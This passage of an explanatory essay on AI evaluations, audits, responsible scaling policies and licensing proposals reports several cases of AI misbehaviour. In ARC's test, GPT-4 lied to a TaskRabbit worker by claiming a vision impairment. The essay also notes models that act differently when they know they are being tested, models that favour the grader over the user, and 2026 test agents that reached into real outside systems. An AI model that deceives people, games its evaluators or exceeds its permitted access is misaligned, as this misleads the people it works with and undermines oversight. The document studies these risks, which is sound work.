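- hiring people through services such as TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI summarised the result as "probably not yet capable".

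ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much help researchers gave the model in a test that became famous because the model lied to a worker. The prompt told the model to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. It also supplied a false name, a TaskRabbit login and a debit card with $250. A researcher clicked and typed as the model instructed. When the model encountered another puzzle and proposed giving it to a copy of itself, the researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve it.

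The worker then asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and claimed to have a vision impairment, a lie nobody had suggested. The puzzle expired before the model could submit the worker's answer, and the researcher ended the session. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone in conversation, but poor evidence that it could carry out a plan by itself. Three years later, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) was still correcting the popular version of the story.

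ARC's negative result was limited because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning "before a reliable judgement" was possible. ARC's evaluation team later reported in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) that the released model completed a few more tasks than an early one.

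ARC also tested Anthropic's Claude before its wider release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post about the organisation that ARC's evaluation team became, describes its early work with companies as informal pilots, so it would be misleading to call either exercise a full audit. OpenAI soon began running such tests itself. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's next major model completed some of the steps but failed the full replication tasks in all 100 trials.

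### From a test result to a decision

In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues described what should happen once a developer has a result. The 21 people who wrote the paper included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Christiano of ARC. By extreme risks they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable political and social disruption. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, ranging from cyberattacks and weapons acquisition to persuasion, long-term planning and the ability to tell a test from real use. Their process runs as follows:

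1. **Test the model.** The developer's own staff go first because they know the model best and have the deepest access. Outside researchers and independent auditors test it too.
2. **Assess the risk.** Assessors should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm in the hands of a malicious user, or if the model itself acted against its developer's intentions.
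3. **Decide about training.** Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller models and forecasts what the large one will do. It repeats the tests during the run. A worrying result should lead it to delay or pause, find the cause, change its methods or settle for a weaker model.
4. **Decide about release.** The developer decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. It starts with few users and keeps testing, because users discover new abilities. Even use inside the company may call for tests beforehand.
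5. **Report.** The developer tells regulators, auditors and sometimes competitors about important results.
6. **Secure the model.** The developer isolates a risky model, monitors it, prepares to shut it down quickly and requires two people to approve changes.

Suppose a small model starts finding software flaws that its predecessors missed. Under this process, before training the full-size model, the developer would ask how much better it would be at finding them and would strengthen its own security. A developer that tests only the finished model would learn this only after it had created a dangerous model.

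Reporting results also carries risks. A published result may show a weapons programme what is possible, much as the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was reportedly that it could work. A competitor that learns from the result that it is behind may also be tempted to cut corners on safety.

The process is vaguest about how test results should affect decisions. Shevlane and colleagues wanted a "sufficiently concerning" result to delay training, but did not specify how bad a result had to be. They suggested that in a mature system developers might need approval from an auditor or regulator before risky training runs, and asked policymakers to require outside audits for highly capable models.

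### Three levels of audit

Mökander and colleagues had a broader scheme, which applied auditing to the company and its customers' products as well as the model:

| Level | What the auditor examines | An example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The company that designs and distributes the model | Who can stop a release? |
| Model audit | The model after its main training and before release | Does it reveal private data from its training text? |
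| Application audit | A product built on the model | Does this recruitment tool treat applicants fairly? |

Earlier AI audits had mostly examined products in a single field, such as recruitment or medical diagnosis. This approach works poorly for a product built on a language model, since the firm that adapts the model may not know how it was made. Under the three-level scheme, auditors would pass their findings between levels. If auditors found a bias in a model, for example, the auditor of a recruitment tool built on it would know to look for that bias.

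The scheme drew more on research into discrimination, privacy, misinformation and fraud than on fears of catastrophe, so people with very different worries about AI could agree on auditing. But Mökander and colleagues deliberately left open who should carry out the audits and how to make a company act on the results.

### The 98%

In GovAI's May 2023 survey of 51 experts, 98% of respondents supported dangerous capability evaluations and outside audits. The average score across all 50 statements was 1.39 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents disagreed in only 4.5% of their 2,285 ratings.

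Schuett and colleagues selected their sample non-randomly, choosing sectors, then organisations, then experts within them, and adding some individuals from elsewhere. They looked for people with a record in this field and admitted that they had probably favoured those they knew. Forty-one of the people they invited did not reply, and those who did may have been keener.

Of the 33 survey respondents who agreed to be listed, seven, including Shevlane, had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Two of the survey's own authors had also worked on that paper. Support for evaluations was to be expected from such a group. The survey is decent evidence of what a small professional circle wanted in the spring of 2023, but weak evidence of what computer scientists, safety engineers or the public wanted.

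The statements were also easy to agree with because they did not specify how or when a company should carry out an audit. Schuett and colleagues suspected that more detail would have reduced support. Almost half of the respondents (25) worked at AI companies, and on average they agreed with the statements more than the academics did. They seemed less enthusiastic than everyone else about pausing development if tests revealed sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9), though this difference was not statistically significant. Support was lower for audits of a company's governance (1.3) than for audits of its models (1.8).

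### Can tests bring out dangerous abilities?

Relying on evaluations makes sense only if they bring out dangerous abilities, happen early enough, and change what companies do.

A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a better prompt, tool or round of fine-tuning might have brought the ability out. Evaluators can reduce this problem by helping the model during the test, since a failure is more reassuring if the model had help. ARC, for example, let people help GPT-4 past small obstacles because it wanted to see abilities that were just out of the model's reach.

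A model that recognises the test is harder to deal with. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues warned that such a model might behave well only while being evaluated. They also feared that developers would train models to pass the tests, as Volkswagen had rigged its cars to pass emissions tests, and suggested keeping some tests private. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight does affect their behaviour. Some of the work also showed that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what the user had asked for.

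This weakens alignment evaluations most, since a model may behave well only when it is being tested. Capability results are more reliable because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, although it might hide one it has. Regulators can therefore trust a test that finds a problem much more than one that finds none.

### Do tests come in time?

Until recently, outsiders often received a model only shortly before its public release. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that in 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were using in cybersecurity tests got into outside organisations' real systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a final version could not have caught problems like these, which arose much earlier in development. A model already in use inside a company might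 also tamper with its successor's training before any outsider has seen either model.

The objection is strong against testing only before release, which is what most people had in mind in 2023. It is weaker against the process that Shevlane and colleagues proposed, because they wanted tests before and during training and recognised that internal use might need them too. They also warned that a badly run test of whether a model could spread itself might let it do so.

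Apollo Research also pointed out that many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. An evaluator can't learn that by questioning the model, so these controls need a governance audit.

### Do results change decisions?

OpenAI released GPT-4 before ARC had done the work it needed for a reliable judgement. The case shows that a company can treat an outside test as useful information without letting it determine the release date. ARC's preliminary result was reassuring, however, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded to an alarming one.

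Outsiders can press a company harder if they see more and can publish what they find. In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, under voluntary agreements. Private evaluators began to see more than the models. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. A later review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. But METR left some details out of its published account of evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5 after the company reviewed it. METR's Lucas Sato said that the omissions had not affected the conclusions, and that the evaluation was not meant as robust formal oversight.

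In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The biosecurity group SecureBio has a more limited arrangement and needs approval to publish.

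On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect behaviour such as deception. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

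Critics thought this fell short of the September promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objected that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the arrangement and the choice of partners but concluded that it did not meet the pledge. He is right on the published terms, since an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to most colleagues. Apollo Research did secure the right to publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers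 can at least judge how far to trust a clean report.

Independence remains a problem because the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic is paying for an assessment by Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. METR is in a stronger position. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months.

Even good access may not be enough. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outsiders who investigated OpenAI that summer had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

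## Voluntary commitments by developers

In 2023 no American law required an AI company to test its models for dangerous capabilities or to give outside auditors access. ARC could test GPT-4 only because OpenAI let it. In the second half of the year, the White House and safety researchers tried to get companies to commit publicly to this kind of cooperation.

### Promises, standards, contracts and laws

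A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about its own conduct that no law requires it to make. A standard is a shared specification, so auditors can check different companies against the same text. A contract gives the other party a right to sue. A law binds companies whether or not they agree to it, and the state can punish those that break it.

A company can still face legal action for breaking a voluntary promise. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and in 2011 it accused Facebook of deceiving consumers by breaking its privacy promises. Investors may be able to sue if a company's false statements misled them. A company can also write a promise into its contracts, as Anthropic planned to do by requiring the firms that distribute its models to adopt similar safeguards.

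Voluntary commitments are easier to enforce when they are specific. A regulator could easily show that a company had not published a report it had promised, but would struggle to show that the company had broken a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the wording of one of the 2023 commitments.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups under three headings:

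- **Safety.** The companies would have their own staff and outsiders test models for risks that ranged from weapons and cyberattacks to bias and self-replication. They would also share information about risks with one another and with governments.
- **Security.** They would protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal employees, and reward outsiders who reported flaws.
- **Trust.** They would develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. They would also do research on risks to society and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

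A clause on scope considerably weakened this list of commitments. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and all others already released. Five of the eight commitments had this limit, including those on testing, protecting model weights and public reporting. A company could therefore have released a new model that only matched GPT-4 without testing it or violating the commitments.

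Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed in September. Few of them were likely to build a model more powerful than GPT-4 soon, and the White House changed the commitments to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best.

*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The White House called the commitments only a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected them to provide "some measure of accountability" in the meantime.

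Under the second commitment, companies agreed to set up or join a forum for sharing safety practices. Four of the signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum later that month, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports, partly to help members keep their commitments.

### Responsible scaling policies

The White House commitments required companies to look for dangers but not to do anything in particular if they found one. ARC Evals, the group now called METR, had been working with companies on policies to fill this gap. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that such a policy specifies how capable a model the developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. A good policy would set out the limits, the protections, the tests, the response if a model exceeded a limit, and a way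 for outsiders to check that the company complied.

Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy on 19 September. It dealt only with catastrophes that an AI model directly caused, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic loosely based the policy's "AI Safety Levels" (ASL) on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

| Level | Abilities of the model | Security against theft | Conditions for use |
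|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Clearly harmless, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 (Claude 2) | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Protects against opportunistic attackers | Current good practice, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of self-replication | Criminals and terrorists are unlikely to succeed, and a state would have to spend heavily | Leading experts try to get catastrophic help from the model and fail, and software watches for misuse |
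| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its safeguards. To avoid passing a capability level by accident, it planned to test a model at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts gains from better algorithms. It aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. For example, if the danger began at 600 units, the warning would come at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger it, but would be tested again by 396 units, before reaching 600.

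### What happens when a model reaches a level

Suppose that, halfway through training, tests suggest that a model could give terrorists substantial help with a biological weapon. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would respond as follows:

1. If ASL-3 security is ready, activate it and continue training.
2. If it isn't, pause training and find out whether the tests were too cautious. If they were, write new ones and update the policy before resuming.
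3. If the model really is close to ASL-3, keep training paused until the security is in place.
4. If the model is already past ASL-3, lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. The evidence was less clear than these steps assume. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models had come close to some thresholds, but that it was not sure they had passed them. On biological weapons, the models did well on most quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It adopted the safeguards as a precaution, and because it could put them in place, the policy did not require a pause.

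Anthropic had also been changing the requirements. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define tests for the next level before building ASL-3 models. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to trick the model into helping them than to steal it. This may be right, but the company relaxed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it, and did not need outside approval to do so.

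### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Anthropic, by contrast, assigned a model a single level. OpenAI would release a model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and continue developing it only if every rating was high or lower.

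OpenAI's decisions depended mostly on the risk that remained after safeguards. Anthropic instead assigned each model a level according to what it could do without safeguards, because someone who stole the model could cheaply undo its training to refuse harmful requests. It then considered safeguards when deciding whether to release the model.

Anthropic did not include persuasion among the dangers it used to set its levels. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who wrote the limits also judged whether a model had reached them. OpenAI's board could overrule management on these decisions, and Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its policy.

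### The arguments in 2023

METR thought that people who disagreed about the danger could still support the same policy. If the tests were accurate, a developer would stop only if dangerous abilities appeared, which should satisfy both those who feared catastrophe and those who thought it too early to worry. A company could also adopt a policy within months, and legislators would later have tested practices to build on and experienced people to hire. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that responsible scaling policies were a concrete proposal, while campaigners for an immediate pause lacked a coherent one.

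*What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* summarises several objections from critics. They thought the policies would reduce the pressure for regulation and leave worried outsiders to prove that a model was dangerous. They also saw the policies as little more than promissory notes, since the most important levels were still blank. METR partly agreed, and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In October 2023, after complaints from readers, it edited its page to clarify that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation.

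METR partly addressed the worry that careful companies would fall behind reckless ones. A policy could allow a developer to continue if the risk from competitors was unacceptably high and the developer had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Several companies published their safety policies for the Bletchley summit in November 2023. TIME reported that researchers, in the first outside comparison, found many of the policies fell short of the best practices the British government had just set out. None of the companies, for example, let safety testers check the data behind their models.

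### Did the companies keep their word?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the White House commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each of 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Apple, which signed in July 2024, scored lowest at 13%.

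The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the scores of individual companies fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done this without the commitments, to sell the models.

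These scores measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The highest average, 92% for identifying AI-generated media, is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The wording was also so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgements.

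The study shows that the public still could not tell whether the companies had kept their promises 15 months or more after most of the companies signed, but it doesn't prove that most broke them. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be specific, suit each company's business and require evidence that outsiders can check.

### Anthropic's retreat in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped the general promise to pause. Its main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their chance to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing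 ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing ASL-3 protections. It had planned to require itself, at a higher level, to have security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, but it now recommends this to the industry instead. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all of its competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic cannot. It also promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

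In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI's blog, Williams and Freund report a dispute about how much the company gave up. Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, described the old commitment to pause as implied. This understates the commitment, because the 2023 policy contains the words "we commit to pause", and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called it perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. However, the 2023 policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and the second version extended this exception to any competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

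Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better to admit this than to retain a promise it would not honour. They also pointed out that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a level, since doing so could be very expensive. But they feared that other companies would weaken their own policies without publishing more in return, and they noted that Anthropic would still largely judge its own progress.

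The rewrite is strong evidence for the objection about enforcement, because Anthropic withdrew its most important promise and no one could stop it. It did so before reaching the levels at which it expected the promise to be hardest to keep. METR had foreseen the problem of competition, but its answer required a developer to declare openly that it was continuing unsafely. Anthropic's risk reports could serve that purpose if the company is willing to make that admission in them.

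The claim that commitments would replace law has held up less well. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar policies. Anthropic credits these policies with influencing laws in California and New York and the rules under the EU's AI Act, as do Williams and Freund. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for not following it. But developers still choose the thresholds in their frameworks, so that objection applies to the law as well.

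### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended hacking
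- an internal team to check that this monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it again
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The language about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI admitted that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The accord allows that its measures might eventually become law but creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding".

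The 2026 accord specifies more clearly than the 2023 commitments who must check a company's work, and it also covers models that only match those already on the market. It addresses fewer subjects than the 2023 commitments, which also dealt with bias, privacy and watermarks. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass very different audits. None of its four layers specifies a result that would oblige a company to stop training, and the auditor reports to the company's own board, which doesn't have to publish the findings.

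## Licensing developers, and the objection that it protects incumbents

Under a licensing law, a company would need permission from a public authority before releasing a model. The 2026 accord leaves a company free to release a model even if its auditor distrusts it. Companies, researchers and senators proposed licensing laws in 2023. Critics objected that licences would protect the leading companies, and people have made the same objection to frontier regulation ever since.

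### Permission in advance

Licensing forbids a company to develop or release a model until a public authority has agreed. It is easy to confuse with several weaker measures. Take a company with a new model ready for release:

- Under a registration rule, it tells the authority that the model exists and goes ahead.
- Under a reporting rule, it also hands over information such as test results, but doesn't have to wait for an answer.
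- Under a certification scheme, an outside body, or sometimes the company itself, attests that the model meets a standard. If the scheme is voluntary, the company can release the model without a certificate.
- Under liability law, it can release whatever it likes, and people whom the model harms can sue afterwards.
- Under a licensing rule, it has to wait, and the authority may refuse.

Anderljung and colleagues also described supervision without licensing, in which a supervisor enforces compulsory standards by publicly naming companies that break them, fining those companies or, in the worst cases, shutting them out of the market.

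A government could require a licence to own a large computing cluster, to train a model or to release one. A release licence works like the approval of a new medicine, which a company can sell only after proper testing. Training licences have fewer precedents, but in the United States an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs must register and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues thought a training licence for AI was worth considering because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because a company can make significant use of a model it never releases. A cluster licence applies earlier still, to whoever owns the chips, even if a customer does the training.

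### Five proposals from 2023

Sam Altman made the best-known proposal before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, when Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether they could copy themselves, and independent experts would audit the results.

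Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line. Altman replied that a compute threshold would be easiest, but he would prefer to list capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers below the line would have lighter rules. He also said the licence was meant for systems much more powerful than those of 2023. Altman was more guarded in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he suggested "licensing or registration requirements". A registration rule would not have let the agency refuse permission.

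The other two witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs before any company offered a product to 100 million people. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

Microsoft published its own plan nine days later. It wanted a new agency to license both highly capable models and the data centres that train and run them (Fortune, 2023). Its president, Brad Smith, said the agency would learn about a model's tests before the company deployed it, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* Microsoft's *Governing AI* added a separate licence for data centres running AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. Their operators would need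 a second way to intervene if the software's safeguards failed.

In July, Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as an option for later. They thought it justified only for the riskiest activities, and only if evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought it might be an excessive burden if applied to the models of 2023.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Democrat and a Republican, went further in September. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces their one-page outline, in which an independent body would license companies that met conditions on risk management, testing before release, data and incident reporting. The heading refers to licensing, but the text says that companies should "register" and doesn't state when the body could reject a company. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal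 by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy.

The strictest plan, from the Center for AI Policy, also included criminal liability for developers.

| Proposal | What needs a licence | Who decides | Above what line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May | Developing and releasing models | A new federal agency | A set of dangerous capabilities, or a compute threshold |
| Microsoft, May | Powerful models, and the data centres that train and run them | A new federal agency | "Highly capable" models, as the agency defines them |
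| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Release, and possibly development | Left open | A high risk of large-scale harm |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September | Companies that develop the models | An independent oversight body | General-purpose models like GPT-4, and any model in a high-risk use such as facial recognition |
| Center for AI Policy | Developing advanced models | A federal agency | Advanced models, with limits on open-source ones |

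The last column matters most to a developer. Altman's proposed threshold was above every model on the market, so OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 as before. But the senators named GPT-4 as an example of a model they wanted to cover.

### Why ask first

Supporters of licensing doubt that punishment after the fact is enough when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $100 million. Spending $500 million on a precaution that removes the risk would be worthwhile for society but not for the company. Fines and lawsuits both have this weakness, whereas a licensing authority could require the precaution.

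Some harm also can't be undone. If a company releases a model's weights and someone then discovers that the model can help design a pathogen, no court can recall the copies. The public seemed to support requiring a regulator's approval in advance. Anderljung and colleagues cite two American polls in which 52% and 70% of respondents favored this for certain AI systems.

Licensing depends on the authority being able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. If it can't, it will either approve everything, which gives the public false comfort, or refuse harmless models. CSET noted that the government would have to define the key terms before it could license anybody, and in 2023 most of the necessary tests did not exist. These gaps are a good reason to delay licensing, as Anderljung and colleagues recommended, but not to reject it permanently.

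### The capture objection, premise by premise

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Marcus warned of it at the May hearing, where Altman also testified. He said Congress might appear to act while "nothing really happens", except that the burden keeps small companies out. The full argument has four steps, some stronger than others.

The objection starts from the fact that large firms, including OpenAI and Microsoft, asked for licensing. Microsoft rents out data centres, so it stood to gain if customers could use only licensed ones, although its plan would have let other operators qualify. However, IBM did not want a new agency, and Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing. The requests are a reason to look closely at who would benefit, but a rule that a firm asks for can also be good for the public.

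The next premise is that fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. Suppose a licence costs $10 million in tests, lawyers and staff time. A company that spends $1 billion a year would use 1% of its budget on the licence, while one that spends $20 million would use half. A start-up also has to pay its staff while it waits for a decision.

Critics add that regulators depend on the firms for expertise. When Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new agency, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Anderljung and colleagues accepted the critics' premise, writing that an agency without enough experts of its own is easier to capture. They suggested rotating staff, making officials wait before working for companies they had regulated, and involving a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking. Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted strict conflict-of-interest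 rules.

Critics conclude from these premises that licensing entrenches the leaders. The usual reply is that a high threshold exempts small firms. At early 2024 prices, renting the computing power for a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $520 million, so a $10 million licence would have added about 2%, too little to deter a company that could afford the run. Altman similarly told the senators that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

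The reply is sound only while the threshold stays high, which may not be for long. Altman himself said that a compute threshold would have to change as algorithms improved, and DeepSeek's V3 later showed that a capable model could be trained with far less compute than the 2023 thresholds. To catch such models, a regulator would have to lower the threshold and would then start to cover the smaller companies it was supposed to spare. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help small developers comply, which would reduce the unfairness at some public expense.

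Leading firms can also profit from having no rules, or ineffective ones. An industry that persuades legislators that only its own engineers understand the product may end up regulating itself. The capture objection therefore applies equally to a decision not to create an agency, and is a reason to design one carefully.

### Unfair, unworkable or too powerful

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued that licensing would concentrate power dangerously even if everyone involved meant well. He thought this was a bigger problem than unfair competition. He made the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), which began as a critical review of the July paper.

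Howard reasoned that the developer of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. The only way to make the model "safe" is to keep the full version inside the company and offer the public a restricted service. But whoever has the full version can adapt it freely and use it to build better models. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the few companies with full access will too, and so will the board that decides who gets a licence. He thought such a board might become the most powerful group in the world.

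He conceded that if AI turned out to be merely useful, the rules would do limited damage that "we can live with". His objection is therefore stronger if AI becomes very powerful, which is the case that worries supporters of licensing. He also thought the damage might be irreversible, and he advised governments to wait and learn. Flynn had given similar advice in 2017 but was more worried about an AI catastrophe.

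At the hearing, Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to dominate. Altman answered that there were benefits as well as dangers, because the government would have fewer developers to watch. Having fewer developers makes a regulator's job easier but gives citizens more reason to fear concentrated power, and even a fair, well-run licensing system would not remove this conflict.

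The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Howard cites, listed five risks that would arise if only a handful of companies could develop the best models. If most products depend on the same few models, a single security flaw affects them all, and a person treated badly by one system may be treated the same way everywhere. The companies would also decide what speech is acceptable and could influence people's opinions. Regulatory capture was the last risk on the list.

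Critics also made a separate objection, that licensing is unworkable. Howard argued that anyone can copy a leaked model, and that volunteers could train one together over the internet using the graphics chips in their gaming computers. He said a government would have to monitor everyone's computers to stop them. Neel Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), focused more on the government's task, asking which agency would enforce a licence, how to keep its scope from growing, and what standard to apply while experts disagreed about how to measure safety.

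Howard's two main claims are that ordinary people can easily train or copy the best models, and that licences would leave power with a few companies. These are hard to reconcile, because licences would concentrate power only if they stopped most other people from getting the models. The claims could both be true if criminals, governments and rich firms got the models anyway while law-abiding people went without, but that would require theft to be common and volunteers to fail at what he says they can do. Guha and colleagues' questions are harder to answer, since a government could control every chip and still not know which models to approve.

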